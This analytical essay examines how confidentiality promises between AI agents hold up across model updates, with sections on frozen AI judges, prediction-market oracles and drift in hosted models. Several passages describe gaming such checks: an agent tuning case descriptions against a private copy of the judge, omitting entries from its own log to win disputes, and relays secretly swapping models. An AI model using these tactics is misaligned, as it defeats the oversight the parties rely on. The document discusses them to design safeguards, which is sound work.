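A third draft could permit outputs that reveal little about any one patient. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation, and a training program could come with a proof that it stays within a given limit. The parties would have to choose the limit, because it can't be derived from the words "will not pass patient records to third parties".

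Formalisation settles the first of the three cases, the file sent to another company, if the clause covers copies. It doesn't settle whether B may share the trained model. The first draft permits this, the second forbids it, and the third makes the answer depend on a number. Each draft gives B a definite answer, but the parties can't derive any of these answers from their original promise. They have to decide what they want, and they can do that only if someone thinks of trained models before signing.

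The third case, in which a rented sub-agent reads a summary, is unresolved in a different way. If $P$ is a list of names, the sub-agent isn't on it, so under the second draft B can't send it the summary. This default is safe, but it leaves open whether the sub-agent is a third party. The hospital will face that question when the firm asks to add the sub-agent to the list, and European data protection law and PhysioNet's notice disagree on the answer.

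B may also disclose records without sending anything. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent running on an outside company's servers passes everything it reads to that company, even if it proves that each of its actions complies. The parties therefore need to decide whether the company is an intended recipient. This matters particularly for updates, because the firm might move B from its own machines to an outside provider. The provider would then start to receive patients' files without any new entry in $\text{Sent}$, so the record would still satisfy the clause but omit this disclosure.

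Other formal systems have a similar limit. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, a related language called Alignment Contracts can restrict an agent's effects, budgets and disclosures, but it doesn't cover the meaning of message contents, which is what matters for a term like "patient record".

### Who owes the promise after an update?

The firm remains legally responsible whichever model it uses, so the agreement should name the firm, rather than B, as the party that owes the duty. But the hospital deals with B day to day, so it needs to know whether the new B will act on the old promise, and whether the agent it is talking to is really the firm's.

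Research on multi-agent systems has long separated an agent's promises from its state of mind. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, developed the idea of social commitments in the 1990s. A commitment is a relation in which one agent, the debtor, owes something to another, the creditor. It is part of the agents' social state, which is separate from the cognitive state that holds their beliefs and goals. On this view, a debtor can't escape a commitment by changing its mind, or presumably by having its model replaced.

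*Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) extends the idea to promises to keep something true. A gardener who promises a green lawn doesn't break the promise when the grass turns brown, as long as the gardener restores it. Confidentiality is also such a promise, but B can't restore it after a disclosure, so a proof-carrying contract's requirement that clauses hold at every instant suits it better.

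The theory doesn't help with ontology change because Telang and colleagues assume that each agent's general model of the world stays the same during an interaction, that the agents' models are compatible, and that debtor and creditor agree on the state of each commitment. It therefore has no procedure for when the hospital and the updated B disagree about whether B has violated the commitment. Telang and colleagues prove that goals and commitments remain coherent under conditions like these and work through an example from aircraft maintenance, but they don't test the theory on language models.

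*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) proposes a way to store commitments so that a successor model can use them. The model would hand its commitments to its harness, the software that stores its memory and runs its tools, in a "model-independent, harness-readable format". Each entry would include the intended action, the conditions under which it remains valid, its source, a review or expiry date and a revision history.

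Shen gives a good argument for the extra fields. Suppose an agent's memory contains the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval". A model that sees only this text must act the same way whether the approval is still current or someone has since withdrawn it, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. For B, the extra fields could show that the hospital signed the clause before B could train models, which would at least warn the new B that nobody had considered trained models.

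But Shen recognises that a new model may interpret an unchanged goal record differently. A standard format helps the model find the clause and see where it came from, but it doesn't define "patient record". Shen's paper contains no experiments and describes them as the next step.

Researchers have tested whether stored commitments survive a move to a different model. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent as its identity record, its memory (which includes its commitments) and its own code, and treat the model as replaceable. They moved one working agent from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and changed the harness at the same time. The identity record, the memory, the code version and 22 task identifiers all survived. They also ran five supervised round trips between two systems, in which one system began a small calculation,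 the other finished it and the first then recalled the result. All five succeeded on the first attempt, as did five controls without a move.

These results show that a promise can reach the new model intact, but not that the new model will interpret it the same way, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim otherwise. The tasks were arithmetic, so the two models could hardly disagree about what the terms meant.

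The same work shows why the hospital can't identify B by its memory. If someone copies B's files to a second server, both copies remember the agreement and give B's name. Zhao and Zhao's system therefore blocks the old copy before the new one takes over, so that only one has authority to act. This works if everyone running the agent cooperates. If a stolen copy has its own working passwords, somebody has to cancel them.

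Public registries of agents offer little help so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain-based registry, and reports that most registered identities are placeholders rather than working agents. It also found widespread use of fake identities to manipulate reputation scores on all three blockchains it studied. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue more generally in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that language model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need. That seems plausible for B, because its good record under one model is weak evidence of how it will behave under the next.

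Even the right agent may not use a promise stored in its memory. In a second paper, *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents written identities that included a mission, values and durable commitments, using 16 invented identities and three models. The agents named the identity they descended from in all 48 trials when asked directly, but in only one when asked for a short description of themselves, including where they came from. An agent may still act on a fact it leaves out of a self-description, so the behaviour scores matter more here. These scores, which measured whether agents chose actions that fitted their stated values and habits, ranged from 56% to 83%, depending on the model and the set of identities. Another AI system did the scoring, and a second one gave noticeably lower marks overall. The experiment installed each identity afresh in each model, so it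 didn't test an agent before and after an update.

This gives the hospital reason to put as much of the agreement as possible into clauses that a program checks before B acts, since these work whether or not B remembers them. It also gives the hospital reason not to rely on B's assurances. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) notes that a model can endorse a claim about its identity when nothing in its stored state supports it. If the hospital asks the new B whether it still accepts the agreement, B may say yes without having the agreement in its memory. The hospital would do better to inspect the stored text and then ask B about particular cases, such as the trained model.

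## Can the parties bind themselves to a frozen interpreter?

Some terms need judgement that no exact condition on a record can replace. The hospital and the firm can get this judgement from a frozen interpreter, a model outside both parties that they fix at signing. The firm can then update B as often as it likes, because B's own reading of "patient record" no longer decides whether B has complied.

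### How the mechanism works

The parties would go through roughly these steps:

1. They choose a model and save its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how it behaves.
2. They write the prompt, which contains the clause, anything they want to add about its purpose, and the answers the model may give, such as "complied" and "breached".
3. They fix the settings, including how much randomness the model uses when it chooses its words.
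4. They list the permitted evidence. For B, this might be a log of everything it sent and the firm's contracts with the recipients.
5. They compute a cryptographic hash of all these files and each keep a copy. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly come out different if anyone changed even one character.
6. When a disputed case comes up, they describe it to the model, run it and accept the verdict.

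The hash shows whether a copy is genuine, but it can't restore a lost file. Computing the hash also requires the weights, so if a company sells access to a model without releasing them, the parties can only record the version name and trust the company.

In step 3, the parties have to freeze the hardware and the mathematical software as well as the model. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that the same model with the same prompt can answer differently on a second run, because the order in which a chip finishes its calculations varies slightly. The losing party could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict.

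Let $J$ be the frozen model with its prompt and settings, and let $b(c)$ be the written description of case $c$ that the model receives. The parties agree to replace their own functions with a common one:

$$f_A(c) = f_B(c) = J(b(c)).$$

Freezing fixes $J$. It doesn't fix $b$, because someone has to write the description after the case has come up.

### Three proposals

Prediction markets need such a judge. People buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, so someone has to decide whether it did, and the answer can depend on a single word. In one market, people bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit to a particular event. He appeared in what the BBC and other outlets described as a suit, and the market at first resolved to "yes". Then holders of UMA, a digital token whose owners vote on disputed outcomes, challenged the result, and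 it changed to "no".

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tells this story in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026) and proposes a frozen judge instead. The market's creator would name an exact model version and prompt, and commit both to a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly edit. Traders could inspect the model, prompt and sources before betting, and stay out if they disliked them. At the end, the model would consult the sources, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

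The company Gensyn has since built something close to this with Delphi, a platform for AI-settled information markets that launched in April 2026. A market's creator picks the model in advance, and the model's weights can't change afterwards, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* describes two kinds of judge. Cloud-hosted models can look up evidence on the internet, but nobody else can reproduce their runs exactly. With the other kind, the creator looks up the data by hand, adds it to the prompt and runs the model in an environment that gives identical results on different machines. The creator gets a receipt with the model, the full prompt and a hash of the computation, and anyone can check the receipt by running the computation again.

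The second proposal is the expert that rates hotels in a proof-carrying contract. It gives its verdict before the agent acts, whereas Hall's judge decides afterward. A pending rating doesn't count, and the contract can specify when new evidence allows a recorded rating to be reviewed. Ciliberto and colleagues also allow the expert to be a human reviewer or an image model. Getting the verdict first matters a great deal for confidentiality, because B can't take back a trained model once it has shared it.

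Forethought considers institutions that could pursue the same values for much longer, at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. Such an institution could store an AI system that had spent a long time learning the relevant concepts and discussing edge cases with the founders. It could also store a large amount of data about the founders, which the system could use to predict what they would have thought. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution would restart the system from its stored state and ask for a judgment.

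The institution's other AI systems would only need to follow the central judge and ask it when unsure, so they wouldn't need to know how the institution's rules apply everywhere. B could work the same way. Using a single interpreter prevents many systems from developing slightly different readings, but it also creates a single point of failure. Forethought adds that storing and resetting AI systems could be seriously wrong if they have moral status.

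These judges face very different amounts of change. The judge in a prediction market answers one question that the market's creator wrote in advance, and the expert in the travel contract rates hotels for 30 days. Only the stored judge has to deal with whatever comes up, so the discussion of it is the most relevant to ontology change. It is also the only one of the three that nobody could build and test today in its full form.

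### What the parties gain

Updating either agent doesn't change the judge $J$. If B's concept of a record splits into four, $J$ still has the old one. For the same reason, the firm can't change the verdict by insisting in bad faith that "record" has come to mean only files. $J$ also has no money at stake and can't take a bribe.

Hall admits that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. But Hall argues that traders know which model they are betting on and can allow for its weaknesses, so the judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect.

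This argument is weaker for the hospital. A trader who thinks the judge leans towards "no" can bet on "no", so a known lean needn't hurt anyone. But a lean towards a narrow reading of "record" would always favour the firm, and the hospital could ask for a lower price or a different judge only if it found the lean before signing. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing a proposed expert on borderline and adversarial examples, which would reveal many faults on $E$, the cases the parties expect. But the main reason to appoint a judge is to decide cases that neither side has thought of, and neither side can test the judge on those.

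### Telling an old judge about a new world

Restarting the judge removes any drift from its earlier work, but not the effect of information it needs for the case itself. As Forethought explains, a judge may have to learn many new facts if the world has changed a lot. Even if the world has hardly changed, people can summarise a complicated situation in many ways, which may lead to different judgments.

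A small version of this problem already exists on Delphi. In an example from Gensyn's documentation, traders bet on whether the price of oil will exceed $120. The market's creator finds that the price is $107 and enters it, and the model outputs "no". If the creator had entered the wrong price, the model would have used it, and the receipt would still have passed every check. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* also reports that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement during testing. The company now gives creators templates with places for definitions, sources, decision criteria and edge cases.

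Anyone can look up the price of oil, but a description of an unfamiliar technology is much harder to check and can mislead the judge without containing a false statement.

The parties also can't treat every changed verdict as an error, because a good judge should respond to new facts. Forethought says that the line between drift and a proper response depends on the goal, and gives three reasons to suspect drift:

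- The original judge stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed judge now contradicts them.
- Someone can write a short, faithful summary of the informed judge's reasoning that would convince the original judge that the informed one has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments, or on something else that the judge itself considers irrelevant.

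Copies of the judge that haven't read the new material can look for the first two signs by questioning the copies that have. Another AI system could search for accurate summaries that would make an uninformed copy object. The institution can look for the third sign by giving many copies different summaries, with the evidence in different orders, and comparing their verdicts. The copies can also discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. Forethought expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

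If the copies still disagree, the institution can choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best one. For B, that would mean not sharing the trained model. An institution more worried about drift could refuse to consider unfamiliar ideas, or stop technological change so that unfamiliar cases never arise. The firm would be unlikely to agree to that. A ban on new uses of the data would keep the meaning of "record" stable but would also rule out much of the work the hospital is paying for.

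### The trained model comes before the judge

Suppose the hospital and the firm froze a judge at signing. The judge has a single concept of a patient record, as the original A and B did, and it may answer only "complied" or "breached". Later, B wants to sell a model trained on the files, and each side writes a briefing for the judge.

The firm writes that B has used a statistical procedure to produce a large array of numbers, with no names or readable text, and that another company wants to buy it. The hospital writes that B has made something out of patients' files, and that anyone who types in a patient's name, date of birth and last appointment may get back passages from that patient's notes.

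Both descriptions could be true, since Ronaghi and colleagues found that a model trained on medical notes reproduced them when prompted with details like these. The old judge would probably answer "complied" to the first briefing, because an array of numbers doesn't resemble a file, and "breached" to the second, because a passage from a patient's notes does. The parties wouldn't learn from either verdict that the category no longer fits.

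Using several briefings works here because the verdict changes with the wording, so the parties learn that the case is open. But if nobody yet knew that such models can recite their training text, every honest briefing would resemble the firm's, and all the copies would agree on "complied". Comparing briefings can't reveal a fact that is missing from all of them.

Current models sometimes give firm answers when they should give none. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models settle prediction-market questions with a "yes" or a "no". One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The models received only forecasts from 2023 and 2024 as evidence. All three answered "no", although the index had passed that level. Another question asked whether "Star" appears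 on a Taylor Swift album, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model read it as the name of a performer and wrongly answered "no" with a confidence of 0.75.

Both mistakes show that a judge with only two possible answers may turn a lack of evidence, or a misreading, into a verdict, though neither came from an ontology change. Kota suggests letting models abstain. In the hospital's case, "the clause does not settle this" would be a better answer than either of the others, but B would again have no definite verdict, so the parties would need an interim rule. The judge also might not abstain when it should, because a model can class the weights as "not a file" without detecting any ambiguity.

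A model frozen today would do better on this case than the imagined judge, because its training text covers memorisation. But it would have trouble with things nobody has written about yet.

### Panels of judges

Different models might catch each other's mistakes. Kota tested this on 1,189 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi, using DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model (named as GPT-5 nano in the description of the set-up but as GPT-4o in the results). For each question, all three models received the same evidence from at most ten web sources, and each gave an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Kota then compared the answers with Kalshi's official outcomes.

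Individually, the models were right on 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions. A simple majority vote was right on 82.9% and a vote weighted by confidence on 83.4%. This is a small gain. If three judges are each right with probability $p = 0.82$ and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them should be right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.91.$$

The models tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. On one question, about whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, all three models found figures that implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three still answered "no" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. The official outcome was "yes", which no way of counting three "no" votes could have produced.

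In a second arrangement, the models read each other's reasoning and could then change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models talking the others out of correct answers. But only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, far too few to explain a drop of about seven points. Accuracy was already lower before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the arrangement without debate. Something else, perhaps a difference in the prompts, must have caused most of the drop. So the experiment isn't good evidence against letting copies of a judge discuss a case, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from discussion either.

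Disagreement between the models was more useful than their majority vote. Without debate, the three models gave the same answer on 978 questions and split on the other 211, where the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Unanimous answers with an average confidence above 0.91 were right 97.9% of the time, and the other unanimous answers 75.4%. On split questions, accuracy hardly varied with confidence. Kota therefore proposes settling a question automatically only if the models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest, 52.6% of the questions, to people.

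That is a heavy burden for a market with thousands of questions, but the hospital and the firm might have only a few disputes a year. They shouldn't count on 97.9% accuracy, though, because Kota measured it on the same questions used to choose the confidence threshold, and results ranged from 92.9% on sports to 58.0% on companies. Whether a trained model is a patient record is less clear-cut than any of these questions, and there is no official outcome to check the answer against.

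A panel is also likely to miss the cases that matter most here, those that require a concept the models lack. Three models frozen in the same year will have learned from much of the same text, so they may all lack the same concept and give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Disagreement among them is a good sign that a case is hard to classify with the concepts available at signing, but it doesn't reliably show when those concepts are out of date.

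The parties could partly close this gap by letting either of them challenge a verdict, even a unanimous one. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that an AI judge give a tentative decision with reasons, and that anyone be able to challenge the decision within a fixed period by staking money. The UMA system already treats proposed outcomes as correct unless someone objects, and according to Kota people dispute only about 1.5% of them. The hospital's staff and its own updated agent would know what a trained model can do, so they could spot a bad verdict that every frozen judge had endorsed.

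Someone then has to decide the challenge. Models may be able to help. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that they evaluated disputed markets consistently but were poor at predicting which markets people would dispute. But if the frozen judge lacks a concept, a person or a newer model has to make the final decision. That gives the parties up-to-date concepts but brings back some of the drift they froze the judge to avoid.

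### What else it costs

Freezing a judge preserves its faults along with its concepts. If the judge treats every summary as harmless, the hospital can't replace it without the firm's consent, and the firm has little reason to agree. Hall accepts that people will still have to decide what to do when a model is obviously wrong, preferably through general rules rather than case by case. But someone must still decide which errors are obvious, and the losing party will usually think the ruling against it is one of them.

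A frozen judge is also a fixed target for persuasion. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to get a good rating without being a good hotel. They suggest specifying what evidence the judge receives and limiting repeated requests. Limiting official requests helps less if the firm has its own copy of the judge, because it can test descriptions in private and submit the one that works. The firm's agent will probably get better at this with each update, while the judge stays the same. A neutral third party could hold the only copy, but then the hospital couldn't examine the judge in private either. If markets converged on a few standard judges, as Hall suggests, more people would test each judge and learn its faults, but anyone who found a way to fool one could use it against many contracts.

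It may be easier to corrupt the evidence than to persuade the judge. Hall describes a prediction market on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. In another market, traders correctly bet that a US government shutdown would end on 12 November, but lost because the official website named in the rules didn't show this until the next day. Hall recommends relying on several independent sources. If the hospital's judge sees only a log that B wrote, B can win a dispute by leaving things out, so the log should come from the network or from the tools that B uses.

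The parties also give up later improvements in judgement. Kota's three models are already well behind the best models of late 2026, and a contract that had frozen one of them would still depend on it. The parties could agree to appoint a better judge, but a party that benefits from the old judge's mistakes can refuse.

Finally, someone has to store the judge and run it, possibly for many years, and running it can break the promise. The judge has to read a summary to decide whether it counts as a patient record, so if an outside company hosts the judge, that company receives the summary too. Ciliberto and colleagues require a contract to account for anything that consulting an expert discloses. The simplest solution is to run the judge inside the hospital's own network, which in practice means choosing a model with public weights. A rented model might also change, since none of the provider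 contracts examined in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

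## Does a frozen model keep giving the same answers?

A frozen judge is useful to the hospital and the firm only if a case gets the same verdict next year as it would have got at signing. If they rent the judge, they depend on the provider to keep the same model behind its version name and to keep running it the same way. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how far providers do this. They mostly used moral, legal and business questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about agreements between agents.

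### The same questions a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read a short startup pitch, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros. Only the founder's name and university varied within each comparison. The 36 names suggested different genders and origins, and three of the six universities were elite ones such as Harvard. Facchini made 248,400 calls to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

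Only one of the four models from the first round was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, so Facchini sent it the old prompts again, unchanged.

Facchini compared nine effects of the founder's gender, origin and university on GPT-4.1's answers in 2025 and 2026. A joint test showed that the effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 200 tries). GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than the others in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. A preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. These individual changes are less certain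 than the joint result, because none of the nine stayed significant when Facchini treated the founders' names, rather than the individual calls, as the units of analysis and corrected for making nine comparisons.

GPT-4.1 also decided to invest in every call in both years, but the average amount fell from about €121,000 in 2025 to €116,000 in 2026. So a judge deciding whether selling a patient's file is a breach would probably have been just as consistent. The hospital has more reason to worry about close cases and about any clause that depends on a number, such as a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

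Facchini repeated the 2026 runs after five weeks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large showed no change that remained significant after correction. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and its preference for women also rose. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but this is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the same preference had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run in September. Facchini could not repeat the Gemini 3.7 Flash run because Google has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October.

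These results come from one task, and Facchini repeated each run only once, so there is no estimate of how much a model normally varies between runs. Claude's change could be lasting or could be noise. The cause of GPT-4.1's change is also unknown. OpenAI may have altered its servers, its safety filters or the model itself, and the records from 2025 don't show which model answered.

Replacing a retired judge with its successor is riskier than it looks. Models from all five providers favoured elite founders in all 16 runs, so the general tendency persisted from one model to the next. But DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much founders received towards whether they were funded at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. A year later, DeepSeek-V4 funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave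 those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias was shrinking. Similarly, if the hospital tested a new judge only on what counts as a record, it could miss that the judge had become more lenient about who counts as a third party.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

The previous notation $J(b(c))$ hides several things that can change. We can write the verdict as

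$$J(b;\, w, s, \xi),$$

where $b$ is the description of the case, $w$ the model's weights, $s$ everything the host puts around the weights (chips, software, safety filters, hidden instructions) and $\xi$ the effect of chance. A version name promises at most a fixed $w$.

**Different weights.** Redirects like Google's change $w$ openly, at least for customers who read the changelog, but resellers can change it secretly. *KBF* (2026) points out that a relay, a company that passes requests on to a model's provider, can send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

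In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour, recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and checked for sudden shifts. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. Two of the four providers they contacted didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details.

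They found no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result, because their data stop in December 2025, nine months before Facchini's year ended.

The same weights can give different answers when they are served differently. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so many companies can host them. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared several hosts of one of these models in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint was stable throughout, while DeepInfra's showed a change at nearly every check. A month later they detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

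The way a model is served can change at its own developer too. Anthropic's documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model name. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in August than in June. One measure of how much the order of the options swayed its answers roughly halved, from 0.176 to 0.091. Its sensitivity to whether the question used "approve" or "oppose" stayed at 0.273, so someone monitoring only that measure would have missed the change. The drop was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, so its size is uncertain.

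Two other changes in the same seven weeks would worry a hospital more. In June, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 279 characters of reasoning before answering at the "low" reasoning setting, but in August it wrote none, so the parties could fix a setting in their contract and still get different behaviour. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had previously answered, so a model rented to judge medical disclosures might one day refuse to give a verdict.

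Some of the randomness in a frozen model's answers is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and at temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one. But the parties can't rely on this setting everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature.

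Even at temperature zero, a judge can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because the order in which a chip finishes its calculations varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites a fuller explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, which occasionally makes the model choose another token. The verdict on the hospital's case could therefore depend on how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

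*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. But *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a process needs only its relevant outcomes to be stable. By that standard, the hospital can ignore a change in the judge's explanation if the verdict stays the same.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports how often models gave the same short answer when sent an identical prompt days or weeks later: 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 1. The models' average positions barely moved, even Luna's. This suggests running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, which works well when the judge leans clearly one way but badly on close cases. If a judge answers "breached" 55% of the time,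 the majority verdict will be "breached" only 62% of the time with nine runs and about 84% with 101.

**Different wording.** The same study compared the effects of repeating a question and rewording it, using 1.35 million calls to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers presented moral dilemmas in many forms, for example by swapping "approve" for "oppose" or reversing the order of the answers. For the median model and setting, the form of the question accounted for 90.2% of the variation in the model's position on a dilemma, and repetition accounted for 9.8%.

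Consistency across repeats does not guarantee consistency across wordings. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave the same answer on every repeat for 69% of the wordings, yet its answers still differed a great deal from one wording to another. Letting the model reason at length cut the inconsistency from 0.40 to 0.18 on the researchers' scale. A judge can therefore be reproducible and still decide for the firm when given the firm's briefing and for the hospital when given the hospital's. The test used moral dilemmas rather than contract terms, but both call for a yes or no where there are reasons on both sides.

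### Reading legal text

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on 500 legal questions. One was unstable on 10.6% of them, another on 43.0% and the third on 50.4%. The researchers found no unsound legal analysis in the conflicting answers they examined. The models seem to have argued competently for both sides, as opposing lawyers do in hard cases. One of the models, Gemini 1.5, was less stable on longer questions, and a briefing about B's trained model would be long.

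Only 24 questions made all three models unstable. We would expect 11.5 if their instability were independent, so it overlapped somewhat, but most of it was specific to one model. A panel of judges should therefore be better at averaging out random reversals than at correcting the mistakes that Kota's models shared. These were older models, and current ones may well be steadier.

A frozen model can also be consistently wrong. Some American judges and legal scholars have consulted language models on the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's answers and found at best a moderate correlation. If the hospital and the firm want "patient record" to have its ordinary meaning, freezing a model may fix a different one. They avoid this problem only if they have agreed to be bound by the model's reading even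 where it differs from ordinary usage.

### How long a rented judge lasts

Retirement is a more certain threat than drift. Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of six companies and found stated notice periods of zero to six months. Stated and actual notice could be compared for two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Mistral's Large 2411, and both providers gave less notice than they had promised. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies from their own pages, and the other companies' policies as Facchini recorded them on 29 October 2026.

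| Provider | Minimum notice for standard models | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date |
| Google | none stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason for GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced the retirement on 14 October 2026 and will shut the model down on 14 January 2027, 21 months after its release. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months after the date in its name. A promise of confidentiality ought to last much longer than either model's time in service.

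A contract that named Kota's panel of three judges would soon lose one of them. That judge was either GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026, or GPT-4o, whose listed versions OpenAI will shut down in January.

The parties can't do much about this through the standard contracts, in which every provider reserves the right to change or discontinue the service. The notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit. Facchini's survey is limited because one person coded the passages, with help from a language model, and because large customers may negotiate better terms. A hospital that rents its judge should probably try to negotiate such terms, and should also say in the agreement who decides disputes if the provider discontinues the judge. It can't assume that its tests of the old judge hold for the replacement, so Facchini recommends a new audit whenever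 a provider changes a model.

Researchers have known for a while that providers alter models over time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed considerably between March and June of that year. The evidence about dated versions, which providers offer so that customers can avoid such changes, is newer.

### Holding the weights and repeating the calculation

The parties can avoid the model's retirement by choosing one with public weights and running it themselves. Renting an open model from a host isn't enough. Chauvin et al. and Leshin et al. detected frequent changes in models served this way. The parties also have to keep a machine that can run the model, and they can't use a judge whose developer sells only access.

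Hardware eventually fails, and its replacement may not give identical results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that going from two chips to four generally made the probability of a model's first choice vary more. Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed most of the differences due to rounding, but it doubles the memory the weights need.

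Exact repeatability slows a busy provider's servers. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds up numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and other groups have used this approach to get identical outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if even one request in a batch needs this treatment, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput falls by 56%. The paper proposes running the server normally, then checking the work and redoing it where necessary, but only for customers who ask for repeatable answers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of that method grows roughly in proportion to the share of traffic that needs it, and the obstacles to exact repeatability are engineering problems rather than fundamental limits.

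The hospital and the firm can reduce this variation more easily than a provider can. They may have only a few disputes a year and can wait an hour for a verdict, so they can run the judge on a dedicated machine, one case at a time. This keeps the batch size constant, which removes what Thinking Machines Lab considers the main cause of the variation.

### Checking a model one doesn't hold

If the parties rent their judge, they can at least watch it for changes. The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory trials on smaller models it could detect a single step of further training. But it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, provided. The fingerprints that Leshin and colleagues use need only ordinary text, but each takes 800 short requests. In their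 trials, the next fingerprint revealed a change of model, version, software or numerical precision, while a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

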